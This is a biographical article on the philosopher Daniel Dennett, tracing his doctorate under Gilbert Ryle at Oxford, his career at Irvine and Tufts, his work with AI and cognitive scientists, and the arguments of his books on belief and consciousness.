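# Daniel Dennett: his career from Gilbert Ryle's Oxford to Tufts University

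## How did Dennett come to study under Gilbert Ryle, and what did he learn at Oxford?

Daniel C. Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher who spent some sixty years trying to explain how a physical brain could have a mind. He taught at Tufts University in Massachusetts from 1971 until 2022, found many readers outside philosophy, and in the 2000s became one of the best-known atheists in the English-speaking world. He came second to Jerry Fodor in a 2016 poll on the most important English-language philosophers of mind since the Second World War, as the philosopher Tim Bayne recalls in *The stories of Daniel Dennett* (2024). The Guardian's obituarist credited Dennett with helping to turn philosophers away from the study of language and towards an alliance with science. Bayne thinks this is half right at best. Much of the disagreement is about what Dennett took from Gilbert Ryle, who supervised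 his doctorate at Oxford between 1963 and 1965.

### Ryle, Quine and the problem of the mind

In the seventeenth century, René Descartes held that the mind is an immaterial thing distinct from the body, a view philosophers call dualism. Dualists have long struggled to explain how something with no physical properties could move an arm. Ryle, who held a chair at Oxford and edited the journal *Mind*, attacked dualism in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He did not try to explain how an immaterial mind could move a body, because he thought the question rested on a "category mistake", which is treating a word as the name of one kind of thing when it has a different use. He once asked an Oxford audience what was wrong with saying that a field contains three things: two cows and a pair of cows. The pair is not a third thing in addition to the cows, and Ryle thought that the mind, similarly, was not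 an extra thing inside the body. He mocked Descartes's picture as "the ghost in the machine". Anil Gomes, reviewing Dennett's memoir for the London Review of Books in 2024, explains Ryle's positive view that saying people do sums in their heads credits them with an ability, so there is no need to look for a place in the skull where the arithmetic happens.

Ryle practiced ordinary language philosophy, the mid-century Oxford approach of treating philosophical problems by examining how people normally use words. Bayne gives the example of a pain in a foot that is in a shoe. Nobody concludes that the pain is in the shoe, which raises the question of what "in" means here. Philosophers of this school could work on such a puzzle without doing empirical research.

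W. V. Quine, at Harvard, was a naturalist who regarded philosophy as continuous with science, and minds as part of the physical world that scientists study. His naturalism led him to a harsh view of intentionality, the "aboutness" of mental states, as when a belief is about Paris. Franz Brentano had argued in the nineteenth century that nobody can reduce talk of beliefs and desires to talk of physical things. Quine agreed in *Word and Object* (1960), and concluded that such talk had no scientific basis. Dennett told Nigel Warburton, in the 2023 interview *Favorite Books*, that this passage "threw down the gauntlet" to him. Dennett was as strong a naturalist as Quine and accepted that the reduction was impossible, but he wanted to keep beliefs and desires.

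### From Exeter to Hertford College

The story of how Dennett reached Oxford comes mostly from Dennett himself, and he tells it most fully in his 2003 essay *Daniel Dennett: Autobiography*. He spent his early childhood in Beirut, where his father, a historian of Islam, worked as an American secret agent. After his father died in an air crash in 1947, Dennett grew up in Winchester, Massachusetts. Everyone around him assumed he would go to Harvard and become a humanities professor.

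After two years at Phillips Exeter Academy, a New Hampshire boarding school where he learned to write, Dennett went to Wesleyan University instead, partly to upset those expectations. Wesleyan took him for a mathematical prodigy and steered him into an advanced course, which the logician Henry Kyburg taught to him and one graduate student, and he soon struggled. One night in the mathematics library, he took a break from cramming, pulled Quine's *From a Logical Point of View* off the shelf, and finished it by breakfast. He was sure that Quine was wrong but couldn't say how, and he decided to transfer to Harvard.

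He arrived in the autumn of 1960, as Quine began teaching from the newly published *Word and Object*. The other students included David Lewis, Thomas Nagel and, if Dennett remembered correctly, Saul Kripke. Dennett froze in the final examination and got a B-minus, but he kept working on his refutation of Quine, which became his senior thesis, "Quine and Ordinary Language". He chose Dagfinn Føllesdal as supervisor because Quine would probably have pointed out his errors before he could write them down. He asked Quine to name the best anti-Quinians, and Quine named Noam Chomsky and Ludwig Wittgenstein, among others. Quine brought about six single-spaced pages of comments to the thesis examination, conceded a few points and argued against the rest. Dennett took his BA in 1963.

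Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* was one of the few contemporary philosophy books that Dennett liked, and he could not see why others found Ryle so unpersuasive. He applied to Oxford against the advice of the Harvard philosopher Burton Dreben, who told him that with J. L. Austin dead, nobody was left there to study with. Balliol, Magdalen and University College all turned him down. He was about to send a deposit to Berkeley when he was offered a place by Hertford College, which he had never heard of and had not applied to. He suspected a prank. Years later Ryle explained that he had read Quine's letter of recommendation while sitting on Magdalen's admissions committee and, since Magdalen had no room, had sent the application to a friend at Hertford with a note. Some biographies mistakenly give Dennett's college as Christ Church.

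### The arm that had gone to sleep

By 1963 ordinary language philosophy was past its best, but the many graduate students who had come to Oxford to learn it did not act as if it were in decline. In Dennett's first term, a group of them were discussing Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* and considered a person who tries to raise an arm that has "gone to sleep". The others wanted to settle what we would say about the attempt. Dennett supposed that something in the brain must amount to trying, and suggested finding out what scientists knew about it. They stared at him. In the 2023 memoir, which Bayne quotes, he instead asks whether the numbness comes from pressure on the blood vessels or on the nerves. In both versions, the others thought physiology had no bearing on a philosophical puzzle, and Dennett responded by educating himself in the Radcliffe Science Library. He later guessed that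 he had put five times as much energy into that as into reading philosophy.

Dennett started out knowing nothing about the brain. A friend studying medicine drew him simplified diagrams of neurons, and it struck him at once that a cell with many inputs and a modifiable, branching output was the right component for a network that could learn by a kind of evolution, in which useful connections survived and useless ones died out. He acknowledged that many people had had the idea before him. He valued it because it promised to rid theories of the mind of an inner clerk who reads the brain's messages and sorts them by meaning. Such a clerk explains nothing because it would need a mind too, whereas a blind process of selection could do the sorting without one.

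This project did not suit the degree he had enrolled in. The BPhil required a modest thesis and three very hard examinations. Dennett was poor at examinations and by now cared only about his thesis, and he told Ryle he was certain to fail. He proposed dropping to the BLitt, which required only a thesis, and then taking a doctorate at Berkeley. Ryle offered to recommend him for Oxford's own doctorate, the DPhil, with the BLitt as a fallback if it went badly.

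### The argument of the 1965 thesis

Oxford records the title of Dennett's dissertation as *The mind and the brain: introspective description in the light of neurological findings: intentionality*. Dennett told Warburton that the word "evolution" was in the title, but it is actually in the heading of a section in the fifth chapter, "Evolution in the Brain".

Dennett opened *The Mind and the Brain* by calling the philosophy of mind a "bulwark of scientific ignorance". He argued against dualism that a neurologist could have evidence of a non-physical cause only after finding two physically identical brain processes with different results. Nobody could know they were identical, he argued, without complete physical knowledge of both. On this argument, dualism might be true, but adopting it means giving up the search for physical causes when it has hardly begun.

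He also declined the obvious alternative, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's view that thoughts are brain processes. His reason was linguistic. A physiologist can fully explain a man's tenor voice, yet the word "voice" names neither a part of his body nor some additional nonphysical thing. Dennett proposed not to assume that "thought", "idea" and "image" name things either. He would first explain how a brain produces people's reports about their inner lives, and only then ask whether anything in the explanation deserved to be called a thought.

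The explanation needed a theory of content, which is what a thought, belief or perception represents. The theory had to show how a nerve impulse could be about something when it is much like any other impulse. Dennett began by imagining three strains of a primitive organism that respond differently to a certain kind of contact. The first draws back, the second wriggles, and the third engulfs whatever touched it. If the contact usually comes from something harmful, the first strain survives and the others die off. None of these organisms knows anything, but in the survivors the signal produced by the contact now works as a danger signal. He argued that a similar selection happens within a single brain during its lifetime, as inherited pain and pleasure signals entrench some connections and suppress others.

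He then imagined a dog that will not step onto thin ice to fetch a steak. An experimenter with full access to its nervous system finds one signal of a kind that steaks have set off before, a second that normally precedes an approach, and a third that blocks the second and comes from structures formed when the dog once fell through ice. The experimenter will naturally label these "there's a steak", "get the steak" and "stop". A complete neural history would let him predict every movement without the labels, but he would need either them or a long evolutionary story to explain why the movements suit the dog's situation. For Dennett, then, content is an interpretation of what the signal does, not an extra ingredient in it. That interpretation depends on both what normally sets the signal off and what behaviour the signal then controls. For example, if a burn left the dog no warier of fires,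 nobody would have reason to say its brain had stored the information that fire hurts.

The labels can only be rough. "Beefsteak" credits the dog with distinctions it cannot draw, and "food" with too few. Dennett considered inventing a language called Doggish to fit the dog's own distinctions exactly, but decided it wasn't worth the trouble. His acceptance of rough labels seems to reflect the teaching of Quine, who had argued that two translations of a language can fit all the evidence and still differ, with no further fact making either one right. Dennett said in 2023 that he might be the only person who had accepted this doctrine in its strongest form. His theory is also a reply to Quine, since it gives talk of content a use that talk of impulses cannot easily serve. It leaves open the hard question of where content comes from in the first place. Dennett compared brain processes to written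 words, which have content only when someone gives it to them, but that person has a brain of the same kind. Critics complained for the rest of his career that he had made belief a useful fiction.

In his 2003 account, Dennett added a distinction that he claimed as his own innovation. He arrived at it by trying to work out how Ryle could "get away with" saying so little about what goes on inside us. Facts at the personal level are about what a whole person does. For example, a person, rather than a brain or a hand, understands English or signs a contract. At the subpersonal level, parts of the person interpret the images on the retinas and work out how to make the fingers grasp a pen, and understanding those parts requires studying the brain. Ryle could therefore be right about persons while neurologists studied the subpersonal level.

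Dennett brought an idea about qualia with him from Harvard. Qualia are the supposed intrinsic felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the smell of coffee. Dennett thought that whatever happens in us when we see red only seems to have such a quality. Its intrinsic properties could change without making any difference to the person, as long as it kept the same role in what the person noticed, said and did. His fellow students at Oxford found this even stranger than his classmates at Harvard had.

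In the thesis he supported a version of the idea with an imaginary machine. Television cameras feed an analyser, whose output drives a speech unit that prints sentences such as "I see a man approaching". A dummy can fool the machine, and the speech unit can make a slip, but it cannot misidentify the analyser's output, because no part of it inspects that output. The output simply causes the words, and Dennett wrote that its effects make it the output it is, whatever its physical properties. He explained people's certainty about how things seem to them in the same way. The model owed a good deal to the Harvard philosopher Hilary Putnam, whose papers comparing minds with computing machines kept reaching Oxford shortly before Dennett arrived at his own conclusions.

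Dennett treated pain similarly. A man who hits his thumb with a hammer cannot help dropping the hammer, dancing about and cursing. Dennett held that this compulsion is the key to the painfulness of pain, and asked what sense anyone could make of the pain itself as something beyond it. This is more a challenge than a proof. Some readers will think the pain itself is obvious because it hurts, and the argument gives them no reason to change their minds. The same disagreement recurred over his mature theory of consciousness.

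Dennett's treatment of "aware" best shows how he handled ordinary words. A driver lost in thoughts of home steers round every obstacle for miles and afterwards cannot say what he passed. Was he aware of the obstacles? Dennett replied that the everyday word conflates two ideas, and he replaced it with a technical term for each. In the first sense, we are aware of what we can put into words at that moment. In the second, we are aware of whatever information is controlling our behaviour. Animals and machines that sort oranges are aware only in the second sense.

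### What he kept from Ryle

Dennett finished in two years, the minimum. His examiners were the philosopher A. J. Ayer and the London anatomist J. Z. Young, who was chosen because the thesis contained so much speculation about the brain. It was unheard of for an anatomist to examine a philosophy thesis. Young was writing a book on learning as evolution in the brain, and he found the philosophy intriguing but impenetrable. Ayer kept quiet because, as Dennett later learned, Young's attempts at philosophy embarrassed him. If Dennett's account is accurate, neither examiner can have pressed him very hard on how the philosophy and the speculation about the brain fitted together. More than a week later, a postcard from Ryle told him that he had passed.

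Throughout this time, Dennett believed he was learning no philosophy from Ryle, and he told other students so. When he brought elaborate criticisms of Ryle's ideas, Ryle would agree with the good ones as if they were about someone else's work, then ask what they could repair. Dennett told Warburton it was "like punching a pillow". Just before submitting his thesis, he compared the final text with an early draft and saw Ryle's influence on every page. He concluded that examples and well-chosen phrases can change people's minds when direct argument does not. Ryle thought there were cleverer men around but that Dennett had "a fire in his belly", as Dennett reported in Prospect's *There are plenty of philosophers who would drum me out* (2023).

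Dennett's thesis shows Ryle's influence. He borrows Ryle's awkward questions, such as how many thoughts it takes to think of one's family, and calls the last section "The Ghost in the Machine". His argument about voices closely resembles Ryle's argument about minds. But Dennett disagreed with Ryle about what to do next. Richard Rorty, reviewing *Consciousness Explained* for the London Review of Books, observed that Ryle had thought the analysis of concepts was enough to dethrone Descartes, and that Dennett knew it was not. The difference was already visible in 1965, when Dennett complained that behaviourists, who would explain the mind entirely through outward behaviour, treat behaviour as "only skin deep", even though what happens in the nerves is just as physical.

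Bayne doubts that the break was significant. He calls Dennett "an unreliable teller of his own tale" and argues that his work relied mainly on armchair reflection on everyday talk about the mind, with science as background. On this view, Dennett belongs in the tradition of Ryle and Wittgenstein. Bayne draws his evidence from later writings, but some of the thesis supports him. The dog and the perceiving machine are both invented examples, and Dennett admitted that his neural hypotheses rested mainly on "philosophic and cybernetic considerations" and that he was not a trained neurologist.

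Bayne's reading fits the aims of the thesis less well. Ordinary language philosophers treat usage as evidence, but Dennett found the usage of "aware" muddled, so he dropped the word and coined replacements. He also wanted a theory that neurologists could confirm or overturn, and counted this dependence on science as a strength. Quine held both attitudes. A reader who replied to Bayne on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (*Bayne on Dennett*, 2024) made the same point in general terms, saying that Dennett was at least as much a Quinean as a Wittgensteinian. At Harvard Dennett had thought of himself as "the village anti-Quinian", but at Oxford he found that he accepted more of Quine than anyone else there.

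## How did his career develop at Irvine and Tufts?

Dennett left Oxford in 1965 for the University of California at Irvine, which held its first classes that year. A. I. Melden, who was building the philosophy department, hired only Dennett and gave him almost the whole undergraduate curriculum, keeping ethics for himself. Dennett had no serious training in philosophy beyond his undergraduate courses, so he crammed Aristotle, Augustine, Anselm and Kant and stayed a day or two ahead of his students. The main source for these years is the second part of the autobiography he wrote in 2003, where he recalled that he had never even been a teaching assistant. However, Dennett's *Curriculum Vitae* (2008) lists a year as a lecturer at the Oxford College of Technology while he was finishing his thesis.

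### First publications

Dennett turned the first chapter of his thesis into an article and submitted it a dozen times, but it was rejected each time. Then Wilfrid Sellars, an eminent philosopher who edited a journal, wrote that the draft intrigued him and asked Dennett to clarify a few points. Dennett sent a clearer version within the week. Sellars replied that he could now see what Dennett was doing and thought it unpublishable. After a few more rejections, Dennett gave up on the chapter. He attributed his difficulties to misunderstanding, because his approach was so unfamiliar that he needed a couple of hours to explain it. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Sellars rejected the chapter only after he thought he understood it.

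Dennett's first publication began when Julian Feldman, an artificial intelligence researcher at Irvine, stormed into his office with "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a paper that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had written for the RAND Corporation, a think tank. Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy and argued that its early successes gave no reason to expect machines that think as people do. Dennett disagreed, and Feldman told him to write a rebuttal and get it published. *Behavioral Science* printed it as *Machine Traces and Protocol Statements* (1968). The title refers to two kinds of record that AI researchers were then comparing. A trace lists the steps a program takes to solve a problem, and a protocol is a transcript of a person thinking aloud while solving one. The MIT computer scientist Seymour Papert also replied to Dreyfus that January, in *The Artificial Intelligence of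 Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968).

Irvine's few AI researchers took Dennett into their group, and he became fascinated by the field after Allen Newell, one of its founders, struck up a conversation with him on a visit. The psychobiologist James McGaugh helped teach him about learning in the nervous system. Karel Lambert, a logician and former experimental psychologist, defended B. F. Skinner's behaviourism against him and made him read the experiments as well as the manifestos. Dennett was happier talking to these people than to most philosophers. Although he had studied with Quine and Ryle, he felt like "a dark horse one should probably not bet on".

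### *Content and Consciousness*

In the summer of 1967, Dennett sent a revised version of the whole thesis to Routledge & Kegan Paul, whose International Library of Philosophy and Scientific Method had published many of his favourite books. Ted Honderich had just taken over the series from A. J. Ayer, one of Dennett's thesis examiners. Dennett heard nothing for a year and was afraid to complain, but he finally wrote a timid letter shortly before spending the autumn of 1968 in Oxford. Honderich discovered that his referee had mislaid the manuscript. He recovered it, read it himself and accepted it. Dennett finished the revisions that autumn, and *Content and Consciousness* came out in 1969.

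Honderich also asked him for an essay on free will, in which Dennett introduced the term "intentional stance" for the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. When he presented the idea to his Irvine colleagues in a seminar, all of them attacked it except Jack Vickers, who saw the point at once. The essay, "Mechanism and Responsibility", took years to appear. The bibliography at Philosophie.ch dates it to 1973, two years after the *Journal of Philosophy* published his better-known paper on the intentional stance, "Intentional Systems".

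When the book appeared, Irvine put Dennett up for early tenure and asked him who should referee it. He named Quine because he needed to know whether Quine liked or hated the book, and this was his one sure chance to get him to read it. Quine liked it, apart from some embarrassing factual mistakes. For instance, Dennett had written that de Soto, rather than Ponce de León, searched for the Fountain of Youth.

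In six years at Irvine he never gave a talk in California. His first invitation to speak came from Princeton, where he presented "Intentional Systems" in December 1970. The audience included the logician Alonzo Church and the philosophers Donald Davidson, Richard Rorty, David Lewis and Thomas Nagel. They liked it, and he decided he had to move east, "where it seemed to me the action was".

### The move to Tufts

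That Christmas, Dennett and his wife, Susan, bought a farm in Blue Hill, Maine, and a few months later Tufts offered him a job. According to Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), he looked for work near Boston after buying the farm, which suggests that his reasons for moving weren't purely philosophical. Tufts already knew him because he had taught in its 1968 summer session, according to The Tufts Daily's *Spotlight* (2013).

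He arrived at Tufts in 1971 as an associate professor, became a full professor in 1975 and chaired the philosophy department from 1976 to 1982. In 2000 he became both University Professor, the highest honour Tufts gives its faculty, and Austin B. Fletcher Professor of Philosophy. He retired with emeritus status at the end of 2022. His visiting posts included Harvard (1973), Pittsburgh (1975), Oxford (1979) and the London School of Economics (2001).

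The Tufts department was small and had no PhD programme. Dennett therefore had no doctoral students there to spread his ideas when they took jobs elsewhere, but he thought himself lucky because he did not have to help students finish weak dissertations. He credited Hugo Bedau, who had assembled the department, with making it free of factions, and reckoned that the peace had saved him enough time to write several books.

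He taught undergraduates throughout his career and told an interviewer for Tufts Now's *Our Brains, Our Selves* that they were "bold as brass". He wrote *Inside Jokes* (2011), a book on humour, with one of them, Matthew Hurley, and the psychologist Reginald Adams. When the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould visited Dennett's seminar on philosophy and evolution, the students questioned him so sharply that he took offence and ended the class early. They asked Dennett whether they had done wrong, and he told them he had never been prouder of Tufts students. He and Gould remained cordial but were never close again.

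### The Center for Cognitive Studies

Dennett seriously considered leaving Tufts only once, when Sellars retired and the University of Pittsburgh offered him Sellars's chair. Sellars was the editor who had found Dennett's first chapter unpublishable, and Pittsburgh had one of the strongest philosophy departments in the country. Tufts kept Dennett by creating the Center for Cognitive Studies and making him its director. Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychology, neuroscience, linguistics, computer science and philosophy. The arrangement reduced his teaching and gave him clerical help, his own budget and money for a fellowship. Each year he could award the fellowship to a doctoral student or recent PhD of his choice, or leave it vacant, which gave him the part of doctoral supervision he wanted without the rest.

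The sources disagree about whether the Center began in 1985 or 1986. Tufts Magazine's *The Dennett Draw* gives 1986, and Dennett wrote that he had been able to award the fellowship since that year. But his curriculum vitae makes him director from 1985, and the dean's announcement of his death, Tufts University's *Remembering Daniel C. Dennett, University and Fletcher Professor of Philosophy Emeritus*, also gives 1985. The Center probably existed in some form by then, because the list of former members in Tufts University's *Positions at the Center* includes the philosopher Kathleen Akins as a research associate from 1985 to 1987. Regular funding for the fellowship may have begun a year later, which would explain Dennett's date, but that is a guess.

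The Center stayed small. Research associates, most of them advanced graduate students, received a modest stipend, while visiting fellows brought their own funding and came for anything from a few weeks to a year. Dennett did not advertise the fellowship because he thought vetting applicants would then take all his time. The philosophers Alva Noë and Evan Thompson spent time there early in their careers. Dennett called the alumni his "intellectual brainchildren" and said he hated the word "disciples".

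For its first twenty years the Center did research and offered no degree. That changed after 2005, when Tufts recruited the linguist Ray Jackendoff from Brandeis University, where he had taught for 34 years. Jackendoff had studied under Noam Chomsky and was known for his work on meaning and on the structure of music. He became co-director of the Center and took on the design of an undergraduate cognitive science programme. In his first year, Tufts Journal's *Brainy ideas* reports, he and the psychologist Phillip Holcomb organised an introductory course that twelve teachers from four departments taught together. By 2007 students could take cognitive science as a minor or as a concentration within the psychology major, according to The Tufts Daily's *Tufts linguist searches for meaning at root of words* (2007). Jackendoff thus built much of the subject's teaching at Tufts, while Dennett contributed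 mainly to research.

In 2020 Jeff Stibel, an entrepreneur who had been Dennett's student, paid for two professorships and a consortium to connect work on the brain across the university. Tufts Now's *A new consortium to explore the inner workings of our brains* (2020) announced the Stibel Dennett Consortium, which Tufts renamed the Dennett Consortium in 2025.

### Working with scientists

Dennett spent much of the 1970s learning AI and psychology and writing papers about them. He thought the papers would have more effect as a book, and was about to look for a publisher when Harry and Betty Stanton came to see him. They were starting a firm called Bradford Books from their house in Vermont, and Chomsky and the philosopher Ned Block had told Harry to talk to Dennett. Dennett thought university presses charged outrageous prices, so he offered the Stantons his papers if they would publish the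 hardback and the paperback together and let him veto the paperback's price. In return he gave up his royalties on the first 3,000 copies, which is more than most philosophy books ever sell.

*Brainstorms* came out in 1978, with drawings by Edward Gorey in the advertising, and was read in every field of cognitive science. Other authors began sending the Stantons many manuscripts. When Harry Stanton fell ill with cancer, MIT Press bought their imprint, Bradford Books, and hired the couple to run it. Bradford Books dominated cognitive science publishing for decades. The main benefit for Dennett was that scientists were now willing to teach him. They expected a philosopher to know nothing about their work and were pleasantly surprised by the little he knew.

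In 1978 Dennett went to the University of Bristol on a Fulbright fellowship, where he and the philosopher Stephen Stich hoped to write a joint paper on how beliefs are connected to the things they are about. Both distrusted the standard view, but they could not agree on an alternative. Dennett worked on the problem alone for another year and published the result as "Beyond Belief" (1982). He called it the hardest work he had ever done, and came to think that it was more important to clear up the philosophical confusions of cognitive scientists than those of philosophers.

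In 1979 Dennett went to Palo Alto, California, where he spent the academic year in a group of six working on AI and philosophy at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. The others were John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", Patrick Hayes, Zenon Pylyshyn, Robert Moore and the philosopher John Haugeland. Dennett thought it would be hard to find AI researchers and philosophers with more feeling for each other's fields. Even so, they often talked past each other without noticing, and he came to understand some of the AI researchers' motivations only late in the year.

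Douglas Hofstadter, whose *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had just appeared, visited him there and proposed that they edit a collection of philosophy, science, and science fiction about the mind. Dennett was reluctant at first, but the resulting book, *The Mind's I* (1981), was a great success, and he said that it changed his life. Hofstadter also introduced him to the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, and from the mid-1980s Dennett divided his attention between evolution and cognitive science.

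His closest scientific collaboration was on consciousness. He went on hospital rounds with the neuropsychologist Marcel Kinsbourne to see patients with the disorders that his theory had to explain. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey came to work at the Center, and he and Dennett did a field study of multiple personality disorder. Dennett introduced Humphrey to Jackendoff, and the three of them and Kinsbourne began meeting regularly to discuss their separate projects. Dennett said that he could never have written *Consciousness Explained* (1991) without the others. Jackendoff was still going to the meetings every month or two in 2006, by then with colleagues from Harvard, MIT and elsewhere.

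According to Tufts University's *Daniel C. Dennett, Director*, he co-founded Tufts's Curricular Software Studio in 1985, which developed educational software, and helped design exhibits on computers for the Smithsonian Institution and two Boston museums. The Tufts Daily's *Daniel Dennett, Tufts professor emeritus and renowned philosopher, passes away at 82* (2024) credits his work at the studio with helping to establish the university's first computer science programme.

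A less happy project was the Loebner Prize, a competition based on the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 test for machine intelligence. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a program. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, put up the money, and the first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Dennett chaired the prize committee. Quine, who also sat on it, predicted on the eve of the contest in The Harvard Crimson's *Computer Contest to Be Held* (1991) that no program would fool anybody. According to the dean's announcement, Dennett chaired the first three contests, but in his foreword to Epstein, Roberts and Beber's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2009), he wrote that he chaired the second, third and fourth. He also described the contest in that foreword as a "truncated, dumbed down version"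 of Turing's test.

A hobbyist's program could do well with canned replies and tricks, so Dennett and the computer scientist Danny Bobrow proposed a qualifying round, modelled on the compulsory figures that ice skaters once had to trace. Programs would have to complete tasks such as working out what pronouns referred to or following arguments with unstated premises, and only those that did well would go on to face the judges. Loebner refused, and Dennett resigned. Loebner (2001) recalled that the whole committee resigned together.

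In Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003), the journalist questioning Dennett suspected that academic researchers were snobbish about the contest because it drew attention to their failure to deliver the talking machines they had promised for decades. Dennett replied that nobody enters a Ferrari in a race to the bottom of a mountain if the first car over the cliff wins. The journalist may have been right about some researchers' motives, but that does not answer Dennett's objection that the rules kept the judges from seriously testing whether a program understood language.

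In the 1990s he also joined Rodney Brooks's group at MIT, which was building a humanoid robot called Cog. Dennett explained the appeal of such work in a paper on robots by citing the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's "law of uphill analysis and downhill synthesis", according to which it is much easier to predict what a machine will do when you have built its insides than to infer the insides of a sealed box from its behavior. Cog never became conscious, although Dennett maintained that such a robot could be in principle. In 1995 he brought Brooks, Papert and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky to a symposium on AI and evolution at Tufts. Dennett's *I've been thinking supplementary archive* includes a video of the symposium.

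By then he was writing for the general public, partly to reach scientists. He had noticed that experts from different fields misunderstand each other because they explain too little, for fear of insulting one another. In a book for beginners he could explain everything, and experts could read it without embarrassment. This approach lost him readers among philosophers, some of whom assumed that anything so popular could not be serious. He expected that specialists would not notice the original arguments in his popular books until he restated them in journal articles. He admitted in the third part of his autobiography, *Daniel C. Dennett*, that by 2008 he had published little in philosophy journals for several years except replies to critics.

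### Honours

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected Dennett a member in 1987. In 1986–87 he held a Guggenheim fellowship, which gave him time for research. He is often credited with two such fellowships, but his curriculum vitae shows that he declined the first, for 1973–74, in favour of other awards. He was president of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology in 1980–81 and of the American Philosophical Association in 1999–2000.

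In 2001 he received the Jean Nicod Prize, for philosophers of mind and philosophically minded cognitive scientists, and gave the accompanying lectures in Paris. The American Humanist Association named him Humanist of the Year in 2004, a year after he wrote in the New York Times about being an atheist. He also received the American Philosophical Association's Barwise Prize in 2004, for work on philosophy and computing. The American Association for the Advancement of Science made him a fellow in 2009 (Tufts Now, 2009), and he won the Mind and Brain Prize in 2011. In 2012 he received the Erasmus Prize, a Dutch award for contributions to European culture and society, for his skill in conveying the cultural importance of science and technology to a broad audience. He received the Carl Sagan Award in 2018.

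## What do his main books argue, and what did critics object?

Dennett liked to say that people are made of "trillions of mindless robots and nothing else", by which he meant their cells. In most of his books, he tried to show how something that seems impossible on that view, such as belief, consciousness or free will, could arise from parts that have none of it. His critics usually replied that he had explained a substitute and left out the real thing.

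### Beliefs as patterns

*The Intentional Stance* (1987) gathers and defends the theory of belief that grew out of Dennett's thesis. Its best-known example, a chess-playing computer, comes from his 1971 paper "Intentional Systems". In the example, a human opponent has just attacked the computer's queen with a bishop and wants to know what the computer will do next.

A chess computer's opponent could predict its next move by taking what Dennett called the physical stance: recording the state of every component, applying the laws of physics and tracing the current through the machine until it prints a move. This would work in principle, but the calculation is far beyond anyone. The design stance is quicker, because the opponent ignores the materials and follows the program's instructions by hand, assuming that no part breaks down. By 1971, however, the best chess programs were too complicated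 for even their designers to predict this way. The opponent can instead take the intentional stance, supposing that the machine "wants" to win and "believes" that a bishop is attacking its queen, and predict that it will do what a rational player would, which is probably to move the queen.

Each shortcut adds a risk. A design-stance prediction fails if a part breaks, and an intentional-stance prediction also fails if the program plays badly or the position offers several good moves. Dennett later estimated that the intentional stance usually rules out only nine in ten legal chess moves. But it works on anything with a good enough design, including the products of natural selection. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know it will go toward the cheese, even if we have never studied mice.

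In 1971 Dennett called doubts about whether a computer really has beliefs "misplaced". His definition of an intentional system required only that people could predict the machine's behavior by ascribing beliefs to it, and he described the decision to do so as pragmatic. Because he applied the same approach to people, many readers concluded that, in his view, human beliefs were also only useful fictions.

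Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which physicists can't easily do without even though they aren't physical parts of anything. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are convenient falsehoods, whereas Dennett claimed to find real patterns. Fred Dretske made the opposite objection, that centres of gravity are perfectly real. Dennett joked that the two criticisms might cancel out, but he accepted that he owed a fuller account and gave it in *Real Patterns* (1991).

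Dennett started with a grid of 900 black and white dots. Sending the grid dot by dot takes 900 bits, and if the dots are random, there is no shorter way. But if each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, the sender can state that rule and list any exceptions, which takes far fewer bits. He proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A pattern can therefore exist before anybody notices it, which is not true of a fiction.

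He then turned to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of square cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and all other cells turn off or stay off. This rule determines everything that happens, yet anyone watching soon starts to talk about larger things, such as "gliders", five-cell shapes that crawl diagonally across the grid, and "eaters" that destroy them. In principle, someone could use these shapes to build a working computer of about ten trillion cells and program it to play chess. An observer who knew only the rule would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks to find out what came next. An observer who recognised the chess game could work out the best move in their head and predict which stream of gliders would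 appear.

Dennett thought that someone who refused to talk about beliefs would miss a regularity in how people behave, even with a complete physical description of them. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, but nobody could predict this by tracing the light into his eyes and the chemicals through his nerves.

Dennett called his position "mild realism". Fodor held the stronger view that beliefs are real only if the brain contains matching structures, like sentences in an inner code, that produce the behaviour. Dennett replied that selection can create order without such a code. A bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics although nothing in the bird represents them. This is a good answer to Fodor, but it leaves some doubt about how real the patterns are. Dennett allowed that two people could find different patterns in the same data and both get rich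 betting on them, with no ground for calling either wrong. Two incompatible accounts of what someone believes might then be equally good. Millhouse (2021) still found it unclear how much realism the theory involves, and proposed a stricter test based on how short a program could translate the physical system into the pattern. The charge that Dennett treated beliefs as fictions fits what he wrote in 1971 better than what he wrote twenty years later.

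### The Cartesian theater and multiple drafts

Descartes thought that signals from the senses met at the pineal gland, in the middle of the brain, where the immaterial mind inspected them. Scientists gave up the immaterial mind, but Dennett thought many of them still pictured a place in the brain where everything comes together and becomes conscious. He called this imaginary place the Cartesian theater. He attacked the idea in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), and he and Kinsbourne set out the technical argument in *Time and the Observer* (1992).

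They objected to the theater because anatomists have found no such meeting place, and because a spectator inside the brain would need an explanation as much as the whole person does. They replaced it with the multiple drafts model, in which different parts of the brain detect shape, colour and movement at slightly different times. Once one part has detected something, a central observer doesn't have to detect it again. The results affect speech, memory and action directly, and later results can overwrite earlier ones. At any moment several partial versions of events are in circulation, like drafts of an article passed among colleagues, and none is the official one. What a person reports depends partly on when someone asks.

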